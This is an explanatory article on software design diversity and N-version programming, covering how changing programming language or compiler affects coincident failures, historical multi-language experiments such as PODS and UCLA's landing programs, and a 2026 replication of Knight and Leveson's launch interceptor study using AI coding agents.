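# Programming-language and toolchain diversity for AI-generated redundant software versions

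## Redundant software versions and what a change of language can alter

N-version programming is a way to build reliable software from several programs that do the same job. Different people or teams each write a version from the same specification, the versions run in parallel on the same inputs, and a simple mechanism combines their outputs. Chen and Avizienis proposed it in the 1970s as the software counterpart of redundant hardware, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Railway signalling, Airbus flight controls and nuclear reactor protection systems have all used diverse software, according to Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995).

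Hardware engineers can often use identical copies because components wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so an input that makes one copy fail tends to make them all fail, possibly with the same plausible wrong answer. The versions therefore have to differ. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, state that diversity removes the certainty that a design fault appears in every channel of the system, though one still could.

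The usual way to combine three or more versions is majority voting, which takes the output on which most versions agree. With two versions, the standard arrangement is the 1-out-of-2 system, which fails only if both versions fail on the same input. A reactor with two shutdown programs works like this if either program can trigger the shutdown alone. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* that one good version is enough only if the versions produce yes-or-no outputs that wiring can combine, or if a failing version detects its own failure and stays silent. If two programs print different numbers, comparing them shows that something is wrong but not which number to trust. Researchers still use the 1-out-of-2 system as a measure for programs of all kinds because it counts only the inputs on which both versions fail, which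 is what they want to study.

The basic quantity is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the share of inputs on which a version fails, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use. If versions failed independently, so that one version's failure on an input made another's neither more nor less likely, redundancy would be a bargain. In Salako and Strigini's example, three versions that each fail once in a hundred inputs, any one of which can do the job, would fail together once in a million. But two versions with a PFD of 1% can also form a pair that never fails, if their bad inputs are different ones, or a pair no better than a single version, if the bad inputs are the same. Everything turns on coincident failures, the inputs on which two or more versions fail at once. (In the best-known experiment with human programmers, by Knight and Leveson in 1986, there were many more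 of them than independence predicts.)

To count coincident failures, an experimenter runs all the versions on the same test inputs and checks their outputs against an oracle, a trusted reference for whether an output is right. Each version's list of passes and failures is called its failure vector. Pairing two programs with identical failure vectors gains nothing, even if the programs look very different.

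Cost kept most projects from using redundant versions, since five versions meant paying for five developments. AI has lowered that cost. For *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) collected 24,800 programs for each of three contest problems from 14 language models, whereas the classic human experiments had 20 or 27 versions. The experimenters specified the programming language in the prompt. They could change the model almost as easily, and for most models they could also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next piece of text is. The toolchain, meaning whatever turns source code into a running program (compiler or interpreter, runtime system and libraries), is just as easy to switch. Requesting a second version in another language is therefore about the cheapest precaution available, which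 raises the question of which faults it guards against.

### Four layers at which a fault can arise

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) count every defect in the executable program as a design fault, whether it comes from the specification, the coding, a defective compiler or a mix-up of releases. Sorting these faults into four layers helps when considering programming languages.

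| Layer | Example of a fault | Effect of a new language | Effect of a new compiler on the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A false promise about the size of the numbers | Usually none | Usually none |
| Algorithm | A forgotten case | Small and indirect | None |
| Language semantics | A number too large for its type | The fault can vanish or become a visible crash | None, unless the language leaves the behaviour open |
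| Toolchain | A bug in the compiler | The fault can vanish, unless the languages share the defective part | The fault can vanish |

A mistake in the specification reaches every team that works from it. If the document gives the wrong trip temperature for a reactor, a Java version and a Python version will both faithfully implement the wrong temperature. Littlewood and Strigini allow for a weak indirect effect of language choice, because someone working in a low-level language has to decide more details explicitly and may notice a gap in the specification that a built-in function would have hidden.

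The algorithm is the method of solution, including the cases the programmer considered and the ones they missed, so a missed case remains when the algorithm is translated into another language. The choice of language does influence which method programmers use, though, and Littlewood and Strigini expect the most benefit from pairs that differ in style, such as a functional language and an imperative one. For close relatives such as C and Pascal, they expect little beyond protection against slips of notation, like typing C's assignment sign "=" instead of the comparison "==". Even a large difference in style can fail to produce different methods. They mention an experiment in which programmers who had to write a control program in Prolog, a logic language, ended up imitating an imperative language inside it. Bishop's review of the early experiments also found that the choice of language seemed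 to bear little relation to how often versions shared specification or design faults.

Changing the language directly affects semantics, the rules that determine what a piece of code means. For example, dividing the whole number −7 by 2 gives −3 in C, Java and Rust, but −4 with Python's integer division. Memory safety also differs. Reading past the end of an array in C may return whatever is in memory there, while Java, Python and ordinary Rust code stop with an error. Stopping is also a failure, but a voter can ignore a stopped version, whereas it counts a wrong number as a vote. Every language has traps, though. An index of −1 causes an error in Java but selects the last element of a list in Python.

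The classic toolchain fault is miscompilation, in which a compiler turns correct source code into a program that behaves wrongly. A second compiler for the same language is enough to guard against many such bugs. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this because it costs little, but add that it presumably does nothing against faults in the application itself. A new language normally brings a new toolchain, but the two toolchains can share components. For example, the standard Rust compiler and the C compiler Clang both use the LLVM library to generate machine code.

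### One contest problem, two faults

A small programming exercise shows how differently the layers behave. *The 3n + 1 problem* comes from UVa Online Judge, a website that grades contest programs automatically. It uses a procedure that starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 22, the sequence runs 22, 11, 34, 17, 52 and so on. It contains 16 numbers, so the "cycle length" of 22 is 16. Given two numbers i and j, the program must print both, followed by the largest cycle length of any number between them.

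The obvious program loops from i up to j, which works whenever i is the smaller number. The problem statement doesn't guarantee that order, but all four sample inputs follow it, so the assumption is natural. Given "10 1" instead of "1 10", the loop runs zero times and the program typically prints a maximum of 0. This happens in C, Java, Rust and Python, and under every compiler, because the program specifies a loop in the wrong direction for that input. A programmer who notices the problem and swaps the two numbers can make a different mistake, again in any language, by printing them in swapped order when the problem requires the original order.

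The other fault is integer overflow. A signed 32-bit integer, which is the "int" type in Java and in C on most machines, holds values up to 2,147,483,647, or 2^31−1. The sequences in this problem can climb past that limit before they come down. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the starting numbers whose sequences reach a new record high in entry *A006884* and the peaks themselves in *A006885*. The sequence starting from 77,671 peaks at 1,570,824,736, which still fits. The next record-setting start, 113,383, peaks at 2,482,111,348, so it is the smallest start that overflows.

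On Rosetta Code's discussion page *Talk:Hailstone sequence* (2010), a user described a Fortran program that handled most numbers but went wrong at 113,383. Another user traced the problem to 827,370,449, which the sequence reaches at its 119th step. Tripling that and adding 1 should give 2,482,111,348, but in a signed 32-bit integer the result overflows and becomes −1,812,855,948.

What follows depends on the language, and partly on how the programmer wrote the loop. The correct cycle length of 113,383 is 248.

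| Language and type | Value after the critical step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| C, int | Undefined; in practice often −1,812,855,948 | Often as in Java, but it can change with compiler and optimisation level |
| Java, int | −1,812,855,948, by the rules of the language | An endless loop, or a cycle length of 121 |
| Rust, i32 | None in a debug build; −1,812,855,948 in a default release build | The debug build stops with an error; the release build behaves like Java |
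| Python, int | 2,482,111,348 | The correct 248 |

Java has two possible outcomes because the stopping condition can be written in two ways. If the loop continues until the value equals 1, it never ends, because the negative sequence enters a cycle of 18 numbers between −17 and −272. If the loop continues only while the value exceeds 1, it stops at the first negative number and reports 121. C is the least predictable of the four languages. Its standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume overflow never happens and delete a programmer's check for a negative result. Switching compilers can therefore change what a C program does even if neither compiler has a bug. Rust's behavior can vary even with a single compiler, because one build option determines whether overflow crashes the program or silently produces a wrong value.

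So a C version and a Java version are likely to fail together at 113,383, where a Python version should still give the right answer. The language is not the only factor, because a Java version that uses the 64-bit type "long" also gets 248. In C, unsigned 32-bit integers only postpone the failure to 159,487, according to OEIS records. A later contributor to the Rosetta Code page seems to have run into this problem. For starting numbers below ten million, a C program reported a longest sequence of 616 numbers and a Pascal program reported one of 686, and the contributor blamed a 32-bit type in the C version. The fault came to light because the two versions were compared, which is how redundancy is supposed to work.

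Behind the overflow there is also a specification fault. UVa's statement limits the inputs to numbers below 10,000 and promises that no operation overflows 32 bits. Within that limit the promise is true, since the highest peak is 27,114,424. But uDebug's *The 3n + 1 Problem*, a help page for contestants, gives the real limit as 1,000,000, and the copy of the problem on another judging site, SPOJ, prints the higher limit and the promise together. That makes the promise false. A C programmer who believes it writes a faulty program, while a Python programmer who believes it comes to no harm. This is the exception to the rule that specification faults pass from language to language: a false statement about machine arithmetic does no damage in a language that never needed the assurance. (Some people see the problem coming. Caltech's *Collatz.java*, a modified Java solution to a related exercise,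 stops short of 100,000 so that the numbers fit.)

The program reports only the maximum cycle length, so an error in one cycle length often doesn't affect the output. The Java program that miscounts the cycle length of 113,383 as 121 instead of 248 still prints the right answer for the inputs 1 and 113,383, because smaller numbers have longer cycles, such as 77,031 with a length of 351. It prints the wrong answer when i and j are both 113,383. Bishop calls this error masking, and found that it makes versions fail together even when the errors inside them are unrelated. Here, taking the maximum hides or exposes two versions' errors on the same inputs.

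### Why separate development does not give independence

It is tempting to think that teams which never talk to each other will produce versions that fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this doesn't follow. Imagine the whole population of programs that programmers might write for a specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on x. Later authors call θ(x) the difficulty of the input. Now draw two programs at random and in complete isolation from each other. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

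P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The mean of θ is the average PFD of a single version, so the first term is what independence predicts. The variance adds to this. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is rarely true of real programs. Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing two similar coins under conditions that vary. If each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time. Both show tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25 because they share the same conditions, even though neither coin influences the other.

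The effect can be far larger in software. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and no version ever fails on the rest. Each version's PFD is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If versions failed independently, two would fail together on 0.01² = 0.0001 of inputs. Under the model, they fail together on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as many. Almeida and colleagues use a reliability improvement ratio, R, which is the average PFD of single versions divided by the average PFD of 1-out-of-2 pairs. Here R is 10, but it would be 100 if failures were independent.

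Voting is affected in the same way. Two or more of three versions fail on an input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which in this example gives the voted system a PFD of 0.0028, compared with about 0.0003 under independence. The result looks much better when measured by redundancy effectiveness, which *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines as the share of the gain expected under independence that voting delivers. Applied input by input to this example, voting lowers the PFD by 0.0072 out of a possible 0.0097, an effectiveness of about 74%. This is a fair measure for someone who wants fewer wrong answers from everyday code, while the ratio of actual to predicted PFD is equally fair and matters to someone who needs a failure rate of one in a million.

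AI makes extra versions easy to generate, but adding them improves reliability only up to a point. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, where versions had an average PFD of 2 in 10,000, it took 17 versions to reach a PFD below one in a billion. Five would have been enough if the versions failed independently. On any input where more than half the population of versions fails, adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail. If 60% fail on an input (θ = 0.6), for example, a majority of three fails with probability 0.648. As the number of versions grows, the PFD of the voted system approaches the share of inputs on which most versions fail, plus half the share on which exactly half do. Adding more versions from the same source does not bring it below that limit.

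Repeated requests to one language model, with the same prompt and settings, arguably fit this picture better than human teams do, because they are separate draws from one population. Shared habits from the model's training are consistent with this assumption because they enter through θ, which is how Salako and Strigini treat the shared background of programmers who went to similar schools and read the same books. In human projects, a clarification sent to all teams halfway through can make the versions more or less alike than separate draws would be.

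### Forced diversity

The way out is to draw the two versions from different populations. Forced diversity means deliberately making versions differ, for example by prescribing a different language or method for each. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each population, A and B, now has its own difficulty function, and for versions developed in isolation

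P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both populations. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case both versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the earlier example, the second version could instead come from a language in which 10% of inputs are also hard, though perhaps not the same 10%.

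| Share of one language's hard inputs that are hard in the other | P(both fail) | Covariance | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 10 |
| Half | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 20 |
| One tenth | 0.0001 | 0 | 100 |
| None | 0 | −0.0001 | No joint failures |

Independence is only one possible result, in which the versions' hard inputs overlap exactly as much as expected by chance. The overlap can also be larger or smaller.

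The two faults of the contest problem are at opposite ends of this table. Suppose that one programmer in ten forgets that the first number may be the larger, whatever the language, and that half the inputs come in that order. This fault alone gives each version a PFD of 0.05 and a pair a joint failure probability of 0.005, double what independence predicts. Moving the second version from Java to Python does not change the joint probability, since θ_A and θ_B are equal on every input. Overflow may make θ high in Java for a range that contains 113,383, but it contributes nothing to θ in Python, so it causes no joint failures in a Java and Python pair. The practical value of a second language therefore depends on the mix of faults that programmers, or models, produce.

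Versions in a second language may also be less reliable, which can cancel the benefit of a smaller overlap in hard inputs. If they fail on their hard inputs with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, and half the hard inputs overlap, the joint failure probability is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, the same as for two versions in the first language. Littlewood and Miller derived the best way to distribute different methods among the versions for certain systems in which one good version suffices. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

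## Human teams writing in different languages, 1979 to 1988

Between 1979 and 1988, researchers published five experiments in which human teams wrote versions of the same program in different languages. The numbers of languages and versions in this table come from Bishop's review. The last two columns show the number of pairs of versions in each experiment.

| Experiment | Program | Languages | Versions | Pairs in different languages | Pairs in the same language |
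|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden, 1979 | Reactor trip | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| KFK, 1980 | Reactor trip | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| NASA/RTI, 1986 | Launch interceptor | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| PODS, 1986 | Reactor trip | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| UCLA, 1988 | Flight control | 6 | 6 | 15 | 0 |

Halden is the home of a Norwegian reactor research project, KFK was the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, and RTI is the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina. PODS, the Project on Diverse Software, had English, Norwegian and Finnish teams. A reactor trip program shuts down a reactor if its measurements cross a limit. The launch interceptor program determines from radar data whether an object is a threat that calls for launching an interceptor.

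The five experiments produced 17 programs between them. Four single-language experiments in the same review produced 80.

### The case for prescribing languages

Algirdas Avizienis, who led the work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), made the fullest argument for different languages. When his group defined N-version programming in 1977, it already called for different algorithms, languages and tools wherever practical. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner wrote about Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner thought the best check on a computation was to give it to "separate and independent computers" (people, at the time), and that the check was even better if they used different methods.

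Avizienis worried about "fault leaks", the links through which one mistake can reach two teams. His examples are casual conversations, e-mails, flaws in a shared manual or in common training, and a faulty compiler that both teams use. Isolation rules can stop two teams from talking, but they don't prevent mistakes that come from a shared manual or compiler. Using different languages addresses this problem, because a team that writes in Ada doesn't normally use the C manual or the C compiler. Avizienis wrote that required differences of this kind give "more natural isolation" than rules alone. Littlewood and Strigini later added that ideas are hard to translate between notations, so a remark that does pass between teams conveys less.

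The other half of the argument concerns design. Avizienis listed six things that a specification can require to differ between versions: the programmers' background and location, the algorithms and data structures, the programming languages, the development methods, the tools, and the testing methods. He hoped that such requirements would lead teams to write substantially different programs. He conjectured that more diverse versions are less likely to contain, by chance, faults that give the same wrong result, and that even when two versions do contain related faults, their wrong results may differ.

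The conjecture about wrong results matters for voting because if two of three versions give the same wrong answer, they outvote the correct one. If they give different wrong answers, there is no majority, and the system can at least detect that something has failed. Some of Avizienis's colleagues went further and said that a multi-version system produces a wrong result only when the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, objected that anyone could then make a program as reliable as they liked by having it abort on every run. The disagreement is partly about the application, since a reactor can shut down safely when its programs disagree, but an aircraft about to land still needs an answer.

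### Reactor programs in two and three languages

The early experiments gave less support to the idea than its authors might have hoped. According to Bishop, a significant proportion of the faults in the Halden, KFK and NASA/RTI programs were similar, and the specification was the main cause. (The same was true of an early UCLA experiment with 18 versions in a single language.)

The clearest numbers come from KFK, where the experimenters found 104 faults, only 12 of them from the specification. After acceptance testing, which a version must pass before it goes into use, 18 faults remained. Testing had cut the faults related to the specification only from 12 to 10, but the others from 92 to 8. In ten cases two of the three versions had a fault in common, and because each version was in a different language, each of these faults appeared in two languages. Bishop gives them as an example of how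 programmers who have to fill gaps in an incomplete or ambiguous specification can make the same wrong choice.

Something similar seems to have happened with the launch interceptor program. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, a report for the British aviation authority, Simcox (1988) mentions that RTI's specification had to be rewritten to remove ambiguities and other problems before Knight and Leveson used it for their 27 Pascal versions.

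PODS is more informative because we know which team used which language. Britain's Safety and Reliability Directorate acted as the customer and wrote the requirements for a program that shuts down a reactor when its power is too high. A laboratory of the English electricity industry and the Finnish research centre VTT each wrote a version in Fortran 77. The Norwegian team at Halden used assembly language, in which the programmer writes out each processor instruction. The Norwegian and Finnish teams first translated the requirements into a formal specification language, X-SPEX, while the English team worked from them informally.

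All three versions passed a common set of acceptance tests. The researchers then ran them against each other on about 600,000 test cases and investigated every disagreement, a method called back-to-back testing. According to Simcox, this found only seven faults. Six came from ambiguous or incorrect statements in the customer's requirements and one from the formal specification. None came from the original coding, although programmers introduced two new faults while making corrections.

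Five of the seven faults occurred in only one version, which Bishop attributes to differences in how the programmers read the requirements. The Norwegian and Finnish versions shared the other two, although one was written in assembly and the other in Fortran. The two Fortran versions shared none, so the pair in one language did better than a pair in two. The formal specification, which the Norwegian and Finnish teams both used, can explain at most one of the shared faults, because only one of the seven came from it. At least one must therefore come from the customer's requirements, which the English team also had. With only two shared faults and three teams, chance is as good an explanation as any.

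Back-to-back testing also misses any mistake that all the versions make in the same way, because their outputs still agree. A follow-up project called STEM found such a case when it compared new corrected versions with the supposedly perfect final programs from PODS. The PODS programs shared a fault, which Bishop traces to an incorrect acceptance test. All the teams used the same tests and specification, so writing in different languages gave no protection against errors in either.

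STEM also measured how often faults in early versions of the English and Finnish programs caused failures on the same inputs. One program had 15 known faults and the other 13, making 195 pairs. In Simcox's summary, about 80% of the pairs failed independently or nearly so, almost 15% led to simultaneous failures, and 5% never made both programs fail at once. Most of the strongly linked pairs stemmed from the requirements. According to Bishop, in the pairs that never failed together, both faults affected a yes-or-no value, but one program was wrong only when it gave 1 and the other only when it gave 0, so one of them was always right. This is the negative covariance of Littlewood and Miller's model, occurring between two programs that were both written in Fortran.

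One aim of the PODS project was to compare high-level with low-level languages for productivity and reliability (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1986). Bishop's review draws on PODS, the first Halden experiment and the UCLA work. Teams seemed to make fewer faults in highly structured, strongly typed languages such as Modula-2 and Ada, and assembly language did worst. But the choice of language had little to do with how well the programs performed after acceptance testing. This fits the seven PODS faults. Assembly language gives programmers more chances to slip, but testing tends to catch these slips, and the faults that survive are more often misunderstandings of what the program should do.

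### Six landing programs at UCLA

*In Search of Effective Diversity* (Avizienis, Michael Lyu and W. Schütz, 1988) describes the most ambitious of the five experiments. Six teams wrote programs to land an airliner automatically, one each in Pascal, C, Ada, Modula-2, Prolog and T. The first four are fairly closely related imperative languages, in which a program is a sequence of commands. Prolog is a logic language and T is a dialect of Lisp. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 therefore combine two imperative languages, and Littlewood and Strigini expect little from such pairs.

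Most of the details come from the UCLA researchers, whom Knight and Leveson quote at length. Each team had two members, who received a full-time research assistant's salary for 12 weeks in the summer, when they had no classes. The specification was 64 pages long, and the shortest program had about 1,250 lines of code.

The experiment was the first to use what the UCLA group called its design paradigm, a set of rules meant to keep the teams apart. Under the rules Avizienis describes, programming teams may not communicate with each other. A team with a question about the specification writes to a coordinating team, which replies in writing either to that team alone or to all of them. The coordinators keep all the messages so they can search them for a leak if two versions later turn out to have related faults. They also write the specification, prepare the test data and run the acceptance tests.

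The UCLA researchers counted faults in three stages.

| Stage | Faults | Identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before acceptance | 82 | 1 |
| Testing after acceptance | 5 | 1 |
| Inspection of the code after acceptance | 6 | 0 |

Only two of the 93 faults were shared, which the researchers presented as evidence that similar errors at the same moment were rare. Both shared faults came from the specification. Bishop attributes them to illegible text and a failure to respond to a change in the specification. Neither cause involves programming languages, and the group amended its procedures to prevent both.

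Less reassuringly, identical faults made up a larger share of the faults found after acceptance at UCLA. Before acceptance, 2 of 82 faults belonged to an identical pair, compared with 2 of the 5 that later testing exposed. One pair is very little evidence, but the shift is in the same direction as at KFK, where specification faults rose from about an eighth of the total to more than half. Knight and Leveson, who point out the UCLA figures, suggest that when several programmers are likely to make a mistake, the people who design the tests are likely to make it too. If so, testing removes faults that voting could have handled anyway and leaves more of those that voting can't handle.

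Knight and Leveson's more basic objection was that counting identical faults is a poor substitute for counting coincident failures, because a voter compares outputs. In their own experiment, many of the faults that made versions fail together looked unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs. The UCLA group published no failure rates for its six versions and, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, never tested whether they failed independently. The UCLA versions had about 1.8 faults each after development, compared with 1.6 in the Knight and Leveson experiment, so exceptionally clean programs don't explain the low number of shared faults.

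#### How much was left for the language to change

A landing program calculates continuously, and the versions' outputs must stay close enough for a voter to compare them. The UCLA researchers judged different algorithms unsuitable because they might cause timing problems and it would be hard to prove that their results always matched. The specification therefore defined exactly how to carry out the basic operations, such as integrating a signal over time or limiting how fast it may change. It gave some algorithms as diagrams, and the programmers generally worked through each diagram from top to bottom, whatever their language. It also prescribed intermediate results for the versions to output and compare, which determined where one step of the calculation ended and the next began.

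Error recovery required the programs to share even more of their design. When a version failed, the system could repair it by replacing the values of its internal variables with values taken from the other versions. This works only if all the versions keep the same variables. At one point the versions disagreed because of extra variables that the specification didn't mention and that recovery therefore didn't correct. The researchers called these "underground variables" and banned them. The ban makes sense for recovery, but it rules out the kind of design difference that using another language might encourage.

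Knight and Leveson concluded that the six designs were "for all practical purposes, identical". They considered the main differences reported by the UCLA researchers to be matters of syntax, such as whether a program passed values to its procedures as parameters or kept them in global variables. They also noted that Avizienis's own guidelines call for a specification to state what a program must do, not how. This criticism seems fair, but if the designs were nearly the same, the experiment also provides little evidence against language diversity, since the choice of language had hardly any chance to lead the teams to different methods.

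Littlewood and Strigini are more cautious. They note that the versions in such projects did fail at different points, which made voting between them useful. But one could reply that a better development process would have removed those faults from a single program, with no need for a second. They also mention Prolog programmers who imitated an imperative language in a control program. They don't name the experiment, but the description fits UCLA's Prolog version. They regard that case as probably a pure loss, with a less reliable version and no serious gain in diversity.

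### Separating the language from the team

Even with a looser specification and a full set of failure rates, the UCLA experiment couldn't have shown what effect the languages had, because only one team used each language. If the Ada version had contained five faults and the Prolog version 25, the difference might have come from the languages, or the two Ada programmers might have been more skilled or understood aircraft better. Separating these explanations requires several teams per language.

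To learn whether versions in different languages share fewer faults, one has to compare them with versions in the same language written under the same conditions. The five experiments contain 25 pairs of versions, and only one pair, the two Fortran programs of PODS, used the same language. With one version per language, it is also almost impossible to tell which inputs are difficult in that language, let alone how far they overlap with the difficult inputs in another.

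The argument about compilers is even harder to check this way. No shared fault at UCLA came from a compiler, but the six versions were in six languages and had no compiler in common. The result would be the same whether using different compilers had prevented shared compiler faults or there had been none to prevent.

The UCLA group wasn't trying to isolate the effect of language. Avizienis says the group ran its experiments to develop the process and to study the types and causes of faults. It played down numerical predictions, he says, because any result would reflect the process, specification and programmers of the time. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that even a large and expensive experiment would settle the question, because a result for one system may not carry over to the next.

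Two later projects offer comparisons that the original five lack. The first returned to the automatic landing problem. Lyu and He (1993), in *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm*, gave a revised specification to 15 teams, with 40 students in all, who all used the same language. In Bishop's comparison, the six UCLA versions and twelve versions from the new project each had two similar faults, and no fault appeared in more than two versions. Twelve versions form 66 pairs, compared with 15 at UCLA, so shared faults were if anything rarer per pair without the different languages. After acceptance testing, the experimenters found no faults that came from the specification.

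The comparison doesn't show that a single language is better, because the specification had already been through one experiment, the rules had improved, and the acceptance tests were much more extensive. It does show that a low number of shared faults, the main result in favour of the UCLA approach, doesn't require different languages. The process alone can make a large difference. Bishop reports that in a NASA project with 20 Pascal versions, the average group of three failed only about 4 times less often than a single version. In Lyu and He's project the figure was about 13, even before the last round of acceptance tests. An effect of language would be hard to detect among differences this large between single-language projects.

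The other comparison concerns the same NASA project, from 1985. The program was part of a navigation system and had to work out an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might have failed. Thirty-four teams in Hong Kong wrote it again in C in 2002. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk compared the faults that the same set of about 1,200 test cases exposed in each project. Five kinds of shared fault from the Pascal versions appeared again in C, including a calculation in the wrong frame of reference, a misunderstanding of the specification and a failure to initialise variables. Cai and her colleagues concluded that common programming problems stayed the same whichever language the teams used.

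Language was also not the only difference here. The Pascal programmers were American graduate students in teams of two, the C programmers were undergraduates in Hong Kong in teams of four, and the two groups worked 17 years apart. But this time the extra differences strengthen the result, because they should have made the faults less alike, and five kinds of fault still recurred. The main reservation is that Pascal and C are very similar. A version in Prolog might have had different faults.

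With this many versions, we can also estimate how often two versions would share a particular fault. The sensors delivered 12-bit readings, and programs had to discard any higher bits before using the readings. Eleven of the 20 Pascal teams and 4 of the 34 C teams forgot to do this. Before testing removed the fault, two randomly chosen Pascal versions would both have had it 29% of the time, a Pascal and a C version 6% of the time, and two C versions 1% of the time. Replacing one Pascal version in a pair with a C version would have made this shared fault less likely, but replacing both would have reduced it further. The language may not explain the difference, because the Hong Kong teams worked from a later and better version of the specification.

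## Coding agents write the launch interceptor program in Pascal, Python and Rust

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether program versions fail independently. It used 27 versions of the launch interceptor program, all written in Pascal. Forty years later, three researchers gave the same specification to AI coding agents and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Comparing the two experiments shows whether models working in different languages share the mistakes that people shared in Pascal.

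The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, which stand for radar echoes, and parameters such as lengths and radii. It checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric. One is whether any three consecutive points are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program then combines the 15 answers into a 15-by-15 table of true and false values, reduces the table to a list of 15, and orders a launch only if every value in the list is true. The table, the list and the decision make 241 yes-or-no outputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

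### Twenty-seven Pascal programs

Nine of the programmers were students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other and gave them 15 worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs, which followed a profile that people at Boeing considered realistic.

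Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If each version had failed as often as it did but independently of the others, two or more would be expected to fail together on only about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code post by the software engineer Derek Jones.

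Knight and Leveson expressed the gap as a statistic called z. From the failure rates of the single versions, they calculated the probability P that two or more would fail on the same input if failures were independent. With n inputs and K observed coincident failures,

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

The numerator is the excess over the expected number, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the count. Because P is tiny, the standard deviation, about 11 here, is close to the square root of the expected number. The excess was about 1,130, so z came to 100.51. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level. A large z means chance is a very poor explanation for the coincidences, but it doesn't measure how similar the versions are.

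The students also used two toolchains. Those in Virginia wrote for a Pascal compiler from the University of Hull on Prime computers, and those in Irvine for a Berkeley compiler on VAX machines. As Knight and Leveson told their critics, all the correlated failures involved versions from both universities, so the differences in compiler, computer and campus did not prevent shared faults.

The faults may explain why. The experimenters found 45 and described four in detail. Two of the four were slips that didn't lead to correlated failures. In one, a student wrote a function with a path that never set a result, so the function returned whatever was in memory. This caused 607 failures. None of the compilers in the experiment checked for this mistake, but Rust's compiler rejects such a function. The other slip was a wrong array index, y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures and is hard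 for any compiler to spot.

The two correlated faults were mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees, and the program had to compare all numbers to only six significant digits, so two different angles could count as equal. The other fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle formed at one of the points may be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. The same mistake can produce different failure vectors when the surrounding algorithms differ. One version failed 231 times because of this fault and another only 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

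In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined all the faults and found two sources of coincident failures. Sometimes programmers made equivalent logical errors because some parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases the errors looked different but caused failures on the same special inputs. The researchers expected minor changes to the development environment, such as using different programming languages, to do little to reduce such faults. This was a judgement from reading the faults, since their data contained only Pascal programs.

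### The same specification for coding agents

In June 2026 Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus published the test that Brilliant and her colleagues couldn't run, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. A coding agent is a language model together with a harness, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and correct its own work. The researchers used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and asked each combination for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, 69 in all. Every agent received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples, the code of the six-digit comparison function and a short instruction, but no suggested algorithm.

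Unlike the human multi-language projects, which had one team per language, this design gave all three languages to the same 23 models.

Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others never delivered the required program, five crashed at once and four gave a wrong answer. The language affected the pass rate, with 18 of 23 attempts passing in Python, 17 in Rust and 13 in Pascal. As Shape of Code points out, the agents that failed got no chance to fix their code.

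The 48 admitted versions then ran on a million inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, two failed on fewer than 100 inputs, 18 on between 100 and 1,000, and one Python version on 10,469. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. The z-score is 29.20, so the agents' versions, like the students', did not fail independently.

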